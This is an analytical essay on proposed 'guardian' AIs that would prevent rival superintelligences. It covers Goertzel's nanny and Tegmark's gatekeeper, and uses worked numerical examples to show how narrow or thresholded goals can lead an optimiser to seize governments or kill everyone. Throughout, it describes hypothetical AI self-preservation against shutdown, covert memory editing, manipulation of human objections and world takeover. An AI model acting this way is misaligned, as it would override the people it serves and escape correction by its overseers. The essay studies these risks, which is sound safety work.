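# Guardian AIs with Narrow Mandates and the Danger of Minimal Sufficient Actions

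## What is a guardian AI, and why give it a narrow mandate?

A guardian AI is a proposed advanced AI whose job is to prevent a specific disaster. In most proposals, that disaster is the creation of other, dangerous AIs, so its instruction would be roughly "prevent other AIs from arising". Nobody has built a guardian AI. The proposals concern a time when somebody can build superintelligence, which the physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Superintelligence survey* (2017) as general intelligence far beyond human level. They assume that one safe superintelligence does not protect anyone from an unsafe one that another laboratory builds.

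*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls a safety measure local if it affects a single AI. Examples include giving an AI good ethics, aligning its goals with human ones, and confining it to a secure computer. A global solution has to cover every AI that anyone might build. Even perfect local work at a careful laboratory doesn't change what a careless laboratory does in another country.

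The risk also compounds over time. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) considers a future in which each AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff (an AI quickly improving itself far past human level) that ends in existential catastrophe. Humanity's chances of survival then decay exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If each project independently carries a risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a risk of 2% each, the chance of surviving a hundred projects is about 13%. (The 2% is arbitrary, but a hundred is roughly the number of AI teams that Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019, though most of those teams were not trying to build general intelligence.) A guardian AI would keep *n* from growing, whereas making one project safer reduces only that project's risk.

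A guardian's mandate is what its makers tell it to achieve, along with any limits on how it may do so. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, treats intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. It follows that a superintelligence's goals will tend to prevail over ours where the two conflict, so its makers need to get those goals right. The case for a narrow mandate is that nobody knows how to write down all of human values, and a goal that mentions only one thing looks much easier to state and check.

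### Goertzel's nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny" that would hold dangerous technology in check while people work out what to do next. He argues from five premises. First, nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and money. Third, that same advance makes humans less able to watch for such damage. Fourth, a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of ours. The fifth is a value judgement that restraining new technology permanently, or for a very long time, would be bad. The nanny is therefore meant to be temporary, as its name suggests.

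The nanny would have intelligence "somewhat above the human level", although Goertzel glosses this as the gap between humans and apes, which is not a small one. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control of a very large number of robots, and connections to cars, buildings and factories. Its makers would program in these goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
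- a mandate to give up its power to a smarter AI before 200 years have passed
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods such as food, housing and computers
- a mandate to stop people from developing technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they heard about it beforehand
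- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals

This guardian has a wide mandate. Only one item on the list deals with stopping other people's technology, and the AI is also ordered to help end disease and death. The nanny itself would have to predict which actions people would oppose, because the inhibition against unpopular actions involves no vote.

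Goertzel also describes how the nanny decides: it picks the actions that "it rationally calculates will best help it achieve those goals". This is a plain-words account of what decision theorists call an expected-utility maximiser. A utility function is the exact version of a goal. It gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means that the outcome satisfies the goal better. For each action *a* open to it, the agent multiplies the utility *U* of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

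EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

The procedure has no separate check for excess. A side effect, meaning a change the AI causes that is not part of its task, counts against an action only if it lowers *U* or makes success less likely. The essay leaves open whether a strong inhibition, in Goertzel's sense, is a rule that excludes certain actions before the comparison begins or a large reduction in the utility of certain outcomes. The difference matters when the stakes are high, because a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite reduction but can't restore an excluded action.

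Goertzel concedes that specifying the nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded about having misinterpreted its goals. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. He agrees that the scheme is odious but compares it to government, which he also finds odious and necessary. According to LessWrong's entry on the nanny, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe nanny would need solutions to most of the problems of a fully friendly AI. The later journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently as well as one that only delays it.

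The "gatekeeper" in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) comes much closer to having a single order. It is a hypothetical superintelligence whose one goal is to stop anyone from building a second, while "interfering as little as necessary" in human affairs. Its makers install this goal so that it survives as the AI improves itself. The gatekeeper watches for attempts to build a rival, using the least intrusive surveillance it can devise, and meets each attempt with the least disruptive response that works. It might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers carried on, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, for example by using nanotechnology to erase their progress from their computers and brains.

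A list of minimally disruptive measures includes secretly editing someone's memory, which is a little alarming. The measure is minimally disruptive in the sense that hardly anyone would notice it, but the researchers might choose a different sense of the word.

The gatekeeper leaves people alone unless they try to build another superintelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book's futures, notes that robots slightly less intelligent than humans would be plentiful. Tegmark points out that the gatekeeper would also not try to stop humans from causing great suffering or going extinct. Critics in his scenario complain that it would permanently cap technological progress, and might trap humanity in the Solar System if spreading further required a superintelligence's help. Tegmark likens Goertzel's nanny not to the gatekeeper but to the "protector god", another of his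 futures, in which an AI maximises human happiness while preserving people's feeling of being in charge. That comparison seems right, because the nanny is designed to look after people's welfare, which is not part of the gatekeeper's goal.

### One AI among other plans

Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups: no AI, one AI, many AIs that police each other, and humans inside AI. The nanny and the gatekeeper are both "one AI" solutions, in which the first powerful AI prevents other powerful AIs.

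The "no AI" group contains bans and slowdowns. The 2019 paper dismissed it as unethical, because the world would forgo AI's benefits, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so strong. Others have since worked on it seriously. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the amount of computation in AI training, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. They believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research and forcing more transparency from laboratories, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Like Goertzel's nanny, these plans are meant to gain time,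 but they leave the guarding to human institutions. If one of them can work, Goertzel's first premise is false and the argument for a guardian loses most of its force. People who favour a guardian generally doubt that governments can enforce such limits for long enough.

In the "many AIs" group, safety depends on the group's combined intelligence exceeding that of any single rogue, somewhat as an immune system contains a cancerous cell. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds an economic argument for this arrangement. If humans can flee from one superintelligence to another, competition limits how badly each treats people. A guardian that bars all rivals also prevents that competition. Thompson thinks even a monopolist might behave like a rational autocrat, since it would have an interest in what humanity produces, but a gatekeeper gains nothing from human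 output unless it helps the gatekeeper guard.

The fourth group involves building superintelligence out of people, through brain implants or uploaded minds. It overlaps with the second group because a single uploaded human might serve as the nanny.

Within the "one AI" group, Turchin and colleagues use Dewey's distinction between proactive and reactive AIs. A proactive AI prevents the creation of other AIs, if necessary by starting pre-emptive wars, while a reactive AI lets others come into being and limits the harm they can do or makes their takeoffs safe. The nanny and the gatekeeper are both proactive. A reactive guardian would have less reason to attack anybody, but it would have to contain rivals that already exist, and it could not try again if it failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a small-scale relative of the reactive kind, a "Scientist AI" designed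 to explain the world and not to act in it. It would serve as a guardrail for other systems by judging whether a given question or answer poses an unacceptable risk, and it has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. It protects only against the systems to which someone attaches it, so it is a local solution in the terms above.

A proactive guardian carries political risks. Turchin and colleagues observe that if an American guardian disabled a Chinese project, international law could treat this as an act of war. Other states might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to stop anyone deliberately creating such a guardian, and even the intention to create one could attract the attention of secret services at home and abroad. In a gentler version, people handle the enforcement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a scenario in which the United States reaches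 superintelligence first and then oversees an international safety regime from a position of strength. The scenario's weak point is its assumption that the winner would regard a safety regime as an important goal.

A proactive guardian would also have instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, as a person may want money in order to buy a house. Turchin and colleagues argue that building up military strength is an instrumental goal for any first AI, because it helps both to stop other AIs and to stop humans from switching the first one off. Goertzel had considered a similar argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that AIs of nearly any kind will seek resources and power. He replied that this applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would have none. But staying without equals for 200 years is one of the nanny's own goals, and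 it is hard to see how it would manage that without resources and power.

### Sovereigns, genies and tasks

An AI's autonomy is separate from the number of things its goal mentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI a sovereign if it acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range, and a genie if it carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that the difference between the two is subtle.

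Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, has argued for a stricter kind of genie. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task AGI (artificial general intelligence) as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Such an AI can ask its users questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Describing how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may also be simpler than describing everything that people value. On this view, building a task AGI instead of a sovereign turns an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one, while leaving the AI strong enough for a pivotal act, one that decisively improves humanity's chances. The drawback is moral hazard, because the people giving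 the orders face a constant temptation to misuse the AI.

A goal can be small in two ways. It is narrow in content if it mentions few features of the world, and bounded in extent if the AI can complete it in a limited place and time with limited effort. "Paint this car pink" is both. Curing cancer without harming patients could be bounded, but its content is already fairly wide because the order has to cover patients and side effects. "Prevent any other superintelligence from arising" is extremely narrow but unbounded. The AI can never finish the task, because somebody might build a rival next year, and some further precaution will nearly always make that a little less likely. The gatekeeper is therefore a sovereign, even though its goal is narrow.

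### Four things to limit

People who want a guardian to be safe can limit its goal, the means it may use, its abilities and knowledge, or how long it has authority. The proposals differ widely in which of these they limit.

| | Goal | Means | Abilities and knowledge | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's nanny | Wide: health and plenty as well as control of technology | Nothing that a strong majority would oppose | Moderately superhuman, no rapid self-improvement, very broad surveillance | 200 years |
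| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Narrow: no second superintelligence | The least disruptive that will work | No limit | No end |
| Arbital's task AGI | One bounded order at a time | Few side effects, with questions to the user | What the task requires | Until the task is complete |

The gatekeeper has the narrowest goal in the table but few other limits. Even its limit on means can loosen, since "as little as necessary" permits whatever turns out to be necessary. The nanny's makers give it a broad goal and rely on the limits in the other columns. Its deadline is less firm than it looks, because Goertzel suggests relaunching the nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain unsolved.

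Not every limit makes a guardian safer. A ban on some means may leave only more forceful ones, and a short deadline rules out slow persuasion. Which limits make extreme actions less likely, and which make them more likely?

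## Why might a narrower goal make extreme actions more attractive?

In this example, a guardian's makers have limited its goal and nothing else. Its mandate is to prevent rival AIs (any other superintelligent AIs) for 20 years, and it has five plans to choose from. All the numbers below are invented, but they let readers check which plan an AI with a given goal would choose.

| Plan | What the guardian does | Chance of success, *p* | True harm, *h* |
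|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | Gives governments evidence of the danger, so that they enforce a ban | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| C | Keeps disabling advanced chips | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| D | Takes over the world's governments | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| E | Kills everyone | 0.9999 | 1 |

The chance of success is the probability that no rival arises during the 20 years. True harm measures how much the plan itself damages everything people care about, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (everyone dies).

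Suppose the guardian's utility function gives 1 to any outcome without a rival and 0 to any outcome with one. Its expected utility is then *p*, so it picks plan E, even if it has no hostility toward people. Plan E beats plan D by only 0.0049, about half a percentage point, but that is enough because *h* isn't part of the calculation.

Its makers could instead have it maximise *p* − *w* × *h*, where the weight *w* sets how much chance of success the guardian will give up to avoid harm. The choice between two plans flips at the weight where the extra success of the more harmful plan exactly pays for its extra harm. Moving from B to C adds 0.17 to *p* and 0.19 to *h*, so the guardian prefers C whenever *w* is below 0.17 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.9. The same sum for the other neighbouring pairs gives these ranges:

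| Weight *w* | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Above 70 | A |
| About 0.9 to 70 | B |
| About 0.06 to 0.9 | C |
| About 0.012 to 0.06 | D |
| Below about 0.012 | E |

The guardian chooses Plan B across a wide range of weights. Makers who meant to set a weight of 5 and accidentally set 50 would still get Plan B. If they set the weight even higher by mistake, the guardian would do nothing, which is harmless until a rival appears. Setting the weight too low is much worse.

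*h* is hard to measure because it has to cover everything people care about. Suppose the makers can only count deaths, and that plans A to E then have harms of 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, because a competent takeover kills few people. At a weight of 1, the guardian avoids extinction but picks D, a dictatorship, which scores 0.975 against 0.96 for C and 0.80 for B. With true harm and the same weight, it would have picked B.

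Raising the weight on deaths above 17 helps here because the guardian goes back to B, but it does so only because C and D kill slightly more people than B does. If the takeover killed nobody, D would score 0.995 at every weight, so raising the weight would not change the guardian's choice.

The makers might also build in the reason for the mandate. If a rival would kill everyone, then people keep 1 − *h* of what they value if the plan works and nothing if it fails, so the guardian should maximise *p* × (1 − *h*). Plan B then scores 0.792, C 0.776, D 0.398 and E zero. This formula has no weight that the makers could set wrongly, and it gives no credit for killing everyone, but it still depends on *h*.

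### What the goal leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. In the example, the guardian's objective depends only on whether rivals exist, so lives, privacy and self-government are all unconstrained.

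It isn't obvious why an unconstrained variable should go to an extreme when it could stay where it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical model in which it does. The model has these parts:

- The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes. Each is something people want more of, so true utility rises with every attribute.
- The world cannot supply unlimited amounts of everything. A constraint function, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero.
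- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- A robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and that rises with each of them.
- The robot keeps changing the world until proxy utility reaches, or gets as close as possible to, its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. This is because if an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, which would loosen the constraint, and use the slack to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. That would increase proxy utility, so the process would not have settled.

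This result alone doesn't guarantee disaster, because an attribute's floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which disaster follows, which is that for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, usually because of diminishing returns. The condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this sense: complete optimisation drives true utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

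Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, using values that are not from the paper, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5, so the early results look good. Utility then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, as revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two drop to zero. In the paper's example, utility ends up below its starting level whichever two attributes the goal includes.

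In this model, the guardian's proxy is the chance that no rival arises. The theorem requires only that more of the proxy is always better, so it doesn't matter that this chance can't exceed 1. The assumption of trade-offs also seems right once the guardian has taken the measures that sacrifice little, since further security then requires giving up privacy, computing power or somebody's freedom. The most doubtful assumption is complete optimisation, which requires an AI that never stops optimising and has the power to continue. A real guardian may not meet either condition.

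The theorem applies equally to a goal that includes one attribute out of a hundred and to a goal that includes 99, so it doesn't show that narrower goals are worse than broader ones. A narrower goal does leave more attributes unprotected, and by the first theorem they all end at their floors. A broader goal leaves fewer at their floors, which is an improvement unless one of them is something like breathable air. The guardian that counts only deaths has this problem, because its goal includes two important things but omits self-government.

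In the model, either of two changes prevents the damage. The first is for the robot to hold every attribute the goal leaves out at its starting value, so that any gain in proxy utility is also a gain in true utility. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The second change is for people to replace the goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to them at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. However, regular replacement is a poor fit for guardians, since Goertzel's nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper are both meant to keep their goals.

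*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim is as obvious as it sounds. The essay accepts that driving a variable to an unusual value is likely to push other variables to extremes, but a goal might only require a value that is plausible anyway. The guardian has a goal like this, since there are no rival superintelligences now and it only has to keep the number at zero. Even so, as the essay's title implies, an AI that keeps a quantity steady is still optimising. It has reason to remove whatever might disturb that quantity, which in this case is people.

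### Almost certain is not certain

Each step from plan B to plan E reduces the chance of failure by less than the step before. Going from B to C cuts it from 20% to 3%, going on to D cuts it to 0.5%, and killing everyone cuts it to 0.01%. Most people would stop along the way, presumably quite early. A guardian that maximises *p* compares only the final probabilities, so for it even a tiny improvement justifies any amount of extra effort.

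Even a very modest goal can have this effect. In Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey had taken more care and asked for a full cauldron by one o'clock. That goal is narrow, and it also looks bounded, since it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and allows no result better than "full".

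A broomstick that maximised expected utility would flood the workshop anyway. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick still can't be completely sure that it is, because its camera may be faulty or its memory wrong. Another bucket makes a full cauldron very slightly more probable. So does the bucket after that, and nothing in the utility function counts against wet floors or wasted effort. The goal is bounded, but the search for certainty isn't. (A broomstick that accepted any plan with a 95% chance of success could put the bucket down, though an agent of that kind, a satisficer, has problems of its own.)

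A guardian has a harder version of this problem because it has to confirm that no secret project exists. If it finds no sign of one, there may be none, or someone may have hidden it well. More surveillance reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it, so a guardian that considers a laboratory 99.9% likely to be innocent can still raise its chance of success by closing the laboratory.

A guardian's mandate may also lack the cauldron's limits of place and time, as the gatekeeper's does. To see how much the length of a mandate matters, keep the weight at 1 and suppose that each plan has the same chance of success in every successive period of 20 years. Plan B's chance of lasting 200 years is then 0.80 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11. Assume also that a plan's harm doesn't grow with its length. The scores, *p* − *h*, come out like this:

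| Plan | 20 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | about 0 | about 0 |
| B | **0.79** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.77 | **0.54** | 0.02 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.18** |
| E | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

As the time horizon grows from 20 years to 1,000, the guardian goes from persuading governments, to disabling chips, to replacing the governments. Its concern for harm stays the same, and its goal is no narrower in content. Over a long enough period, a modest plan is nearly certain to fail at some point, so only drastic plans have much chance of success.

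The assumption about harm exaggerates the effect, since a thousand years of dictatorship is presumably worse than twenty. A guardian could also begin with plan B and escalate only if the ban started to fail. But it might expect to be in a weaker position by then, in which case waiting would also lower *p*.

### People are where rivals come from

For most narrow goals, people are at worst obstacles or useful material. An AI that paints cars has little reason to think about people who don't interfere with the painting. But a guardian AI's goal concerns something people do, so its work is aimed directly at them.

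Suppose a thousand groups could each build a rival, independently and with equal probability. For plan A to have a 10% chance of success, each group must have about a 0.23% chance of building one within the 20 years. If the guardian stops half the groups, the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 10% to 32%. Stopping 90% of them raises it to 79%, and stopping 99% raises it to 98%. Each additional group stopped, including the last, increases the chance further.

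If a guardian cares only about the number of active groups, it makes no difference to the count whether a group stops because a treaty forbids its work, its chips have stopped working, or its members are dead. But governments can withdraw from treaties and factories can make new chips, while death is permanent, so the guardian has some reason to prefer killing the researchers.

The guardian also has the usual instrumental reason to control people, since it can't prevent anything if someone switches it off. So people who might build a rival and people who might shut the guardian down both lower *p*, and they may well be the same people.

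*AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's claim, arguing that extreme values are likely only when a system knows its environment perfectly. No real AI will have such knowledge. Plan E has a *p* of 0.9999 because the example assumes that the guardian can kill everyone and knows it can. If the attempt carried a 10% chance that people would switch the guardian off first, plan E's *p* would fall to about 0.90, and a guardian completely indifferent to harm would choose D instead. If a takeover also carried a 5% chance that people would switch it off first, the guardian would choose to disable chips.

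This is a good reason to expect restraint from a guardian that still depends on human cooperation. However, such a guardian is cautious only about its own failure, so its caution protects people only while they can make it fail, and that protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Uncertainty also has the opposite effect on the broomstick, which keeps fetching water because it isn't sure it has fetched enough.

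### What limited goals get right

This doesn't mean that a broad or ambitious goal would be safer. Some writers on AI risk argue that developers should give up trying to load an AI with the right values and aim for "restraint", which means giving no AI a goal for which a larger scale is always better. An AI that maximises profit can use every additional factory, computer and country it acquires, whereas an AI that has to find one cure for cancer gains little from controlling a country. AIs with limited goals like the cancer example have less incentive to seize power, and no single set of values determines the future. People could then keep changing their minds about what matters, which these writers consider important because they don't trust anyone alive today to settle the question permanently.

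The running example supports a version of this argument. Power can raise a guardian's chance of success only as far as 1, so the most it can add is the modest plan's chance of failure. Suppose the mandate were so limited in time and place that plan B had a 0.999 chance of working. Taking over the world's governments could then add at most 0.001 to *p* while adding 0.59 to *h*, and any weight on *h* above about 0.002 would rule it out. With the original figures, the weight has to exceed about 0.33 to make B better than D. A bounded goal thus makes even a slight and badly measured concern for people enough to rule out the takeover. It doesn't help if that concern is exactly zero, because even a gain of 0.001 would then favor the takeover.

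The gain comes from bounding how far a goal extends, though, and a guardian's mandate is narrow but unbounded. Advocates of restraint list preventing wars among the goals that don't grow with scale. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because preventing every war forever would take about as much control over people as preventing every rival. A world of restrained AIs would also need protection against anyone who builds an unrestrained one. The suggested answer is that the restrained AIs would band together to stop it if they objected strongly enough to domination, but this would in effect give them a guardian's job.

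One objection to giving AIs limited goals is that a task can be split between them. If "write a plan for maximising profit" and "carry out the plan in this file" both count as limited goals, then two restrained AIs working in sequence can do what one unrestrained AI would have done.

A mandate with narrow content has a separate advantage, because it contains fewer goals to get wrong. Goertzel's nanny has orders to help abolish involuntary death. An AI that took this order too seriously might obey it by keeping everyone alive indefinitely in complete sensory deprivation. A guardian whose only goal is preventing rivals has no reason to do this, since keeping people alive doesn't serve that goal. Its worst plan in the example is extinction, but an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might produce something worse. Adding goals to a mandate therefore protects more of what people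 value, but also gives the AI more goals that it can pursue in a distorted form.

### A strawberry on a plate

The alternative to a narrow mandate is to give an AI human values as a whole. Yudkowsky's best-known description of this goal is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Alignment researchers often contrast it with a trivial order, such as "put a strawberry on a plate with no bad side effects". Most assume that the strawberry task is easier, but some dispute this. If they are right, a narrow mandate may not save any work.

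The sceptics expect the concept of a given agent's utility function to have a fairly short mathematical description. An AI might learn to recognise agents among physical processes, work out what each is trying to achieve, and adopt the goals of the human ones. "Bad side effects" has no such compact description. Nothing in physics distinguishes a broken vase from a moved one, and the only available list of bad side effects is the list of everything that people care about. On this view, specifying the last four words of the strawberry order would mean specifying nearly all of human values.

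Researchers on the other side reply that humans don't come with a utility function ready for an AI to copy. The AI's makers would have to infer preferences about unprecedented outcomes from data on ordinary ones, while the AI was still weak enough to be safe. They also couldn't check the answer, because a highly intelligent AI can fool the people who rate its behaviour. The researchers also argue that once somebody knows how to build general AI, careful developers may have only a year or two before a careless one builds it too, and that a rough job on a small task could go better than a rough job on the whole of human values.

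This last argument depends on how errors are distributed. One participant in the dispute observed that a description of human values that is off by 5% everywhere would be very good. One that is perfect in 95% of situations and wildly wrong in the rest could be terrible, because a powerful optimiser will look for the situations in which the description gives too high a score. The same is true of *h*. A measure that slightly understated the harm of every plan would hardly change the guardian's choice, but one that was accurate for plans A, B, C and E and gave D, the takeover, a harm of zero would lead the guardian to choose D at almost any weight.

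Another proposal is to restrict what the AI thinks about, rather than list the side effects it must avoid. For example, it might think only about the contents of a small box in which it has to build a machine. An AI that never considers people can't plan to deceive them. A critic pointed out that it could still affect the world outside the box, since fast molecular construction in a one-metre cube might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Supporters answered that the makers could use an AI only slightly more intelligent than people, put the box in Antarctica and watch for waste, which nobody would have designed to escape notice.

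This approach may work for building machines, but a guardian that does its own guarding can't use it. A guardian has to think about people to work out who might build a rival and how to stop them. It also acts on the whole world for twenty years, so it has far more possible side effects to avoid than an AI doing the strawberry task. The strawberry dispute may be close, but the guardian's task is harder to do safely.

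### Is a safe nanny easier to build than a friendly AI?

Muehlhauser and Salamon raise a more general form of the same worry. They object that building a safe nanny requires solving most and perhaps all of the problems of building a friendly AI (one that reliably acts in accordance with human values), so a nanny may be "FAI-complete". On the weaker reading of this claim, anyone able to build a safe nanny could also build a friendly AI. On the stronger reading, a safe nanny already is a friendly AI, and only sounds more modest when described in English. The weaker reading is enough to undermine Goertzel's fourth premise, that a nanny is much easier to build than a friendly AI.

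In a LessWrong discussion that Althaus (2011) started in *LINK*, Vladimir Nesov argued that a nanny AI seems even harder to build than a friendly AI, because the usual difficulties apply with about the same force and the AI must also fulfil a specific wish. Another commenter, jimrandomh, examined the items on Goertzel's list, including the inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how it is presented to them, and the AI could influence that. It could divide an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces, or choose actions too complicated for anyone to object to. People might also come to trust the AI so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

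The same commenter thought that capping an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during testing, but that an AI with full control of the world would have most of the usual safety problems even with the cap. Its goals could drift without any change to its code, because the world changes and so do the categories the AI uses to describe it. A mandate about "computers" or "humans" may not mean the same thing after 150 years. Two of the nanny's orders also conflict. It has to suppress technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, but it also has to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which somebody would have to develop and test while the nanny was still suppressing such technologies.

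Goertzel had already responded to the claim that a nanny would be harder to build than an AI that keeps its friendly goals while rewriting itself, calling the claim "wholly implausible". He argues that preserving an AI's goals through radical self-improvement raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves a large, probably irreducible uncertainty. A nanny would avoid both by staying only moderately superhuman. Goertzel thinks building one would still be a very large and very difficult project, but one of ordinary science and engineering. The essay also recommends getting a sense of how the nanny behaves before giving it much power, and argues that the nanny should be compared with the available alternatives, none of which is risk-free.

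Goertzel admits that the answer depends on how the AI works. He thinks turning a general AI into a nanny should not be too hard if the system has an explicit set of goals, like his own OpenCog project. It might be a serious problem if the system imitates the brain and its designers only weakly understand how it works. He expected the explicit kind to arrive first. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and their developers can't directly edit a list of goals, so the essay's reasoning on this point now supports its critics' view.

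Goertzel seems right that a nanny avoids one major problem, which is how to keep a goal stable during self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon's "most" is therefore easier to defend than their "all". The nanny's makers still have to say what counts as harm, make sure that the AI interprets this as they intended, and keep it open to correction without letting just anybody correct it. The nanny avoids the stability problem because its intelligence is capped, not because of the content of its goals. Tegmark's gatekeeper has a far narrower goal, but it improves itself without limit, so its makers would also have to solve the stability problem.

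## Is the smallest action that suffices also the safest?

A guardian that maximises its chance of success has no reason to stop at a modest plan. Its makers could instead decide how much success is enough and have the guardian do the least that achieves it, much as Tegmark's gatekeeper interferes "as little as necessary". To write this rule exactly, let *p*(*a*) be the chance that action *a* succeeds, *c*(*a*) its cost on some chosen measure, and *t* the chance of success that the makers require. The guardian then chooses

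the action *a* with the lowest *c*(*a*), among those with *p*(*a*) ≥ *t*

The rule for selecting the minimal sufficient action leaves the makers to choose the threshold *t* and the cost measure *c*, and the outcome depends almost entirely on those two choices.

### How much success is enough?

Suppose that the makers can somehow measure true harm, *h*, and use it as the cost. With the five plans from the running example, the guardian chooses as follows:

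| Threshold *t* | Plan chosen | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | A: does nothing | 0 |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.80 | B: persuades governments | 0.01 |
| Above 0.80, up to 0.97 | C: disables chips | 0.20 |
| Above 0.97, up to 0.995 | D: takes over governments | 0.60 |
| Above 0.995, up to 0.9999 | E: kills everyone | 1 |

The guardian therefore chooses plans B, C, D and E at thresholds of 0.75, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 respectively. All four thresholds would look normal in an engineering specification, and 99.9% reliability would be a fairly low requirement for a bridge. Yet at 0.999 the guardian kills everyone, even though it measures harm perfectly and picks the least harmful plan that meets the threshold.

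Researchers who program robots to plan under uncertainty have studied the same choice. They use the term "dead end" for a state, such as a crash, from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes two ways to handle unavoidable dead ends. The designer can give them a finite penalty and minimise the expected total penalty, which amounts to the weighted sum of success and harm in the previous section. Or the designer can make the penalty infinite, in which case the natural first objective is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal. For a guardian, the dead end is a rival. If its makers treat a rival as infinitely bad, they will get plan E, whatever else they specify about harm.

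Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that putting the chance of success first can make a robot overly conservative. A guardian that did this would kill everyone, because no other plan is less likely to fail. Otsubo instead minimises cost among the policies whose chance of failure stays below a chosen limit, which is the guardian's rule with a limit of 1 − *t*. The best policy under this rule can be a random mixture of plans. If *t* is 0.98, for example, the guardian could disable chips with probability 0.6 and take over the world's governments with probability 0.4. This gives exactly a 0.98 chance of success and an expected harm of 0.36, compared with 0.60 if it always chose the takeover.

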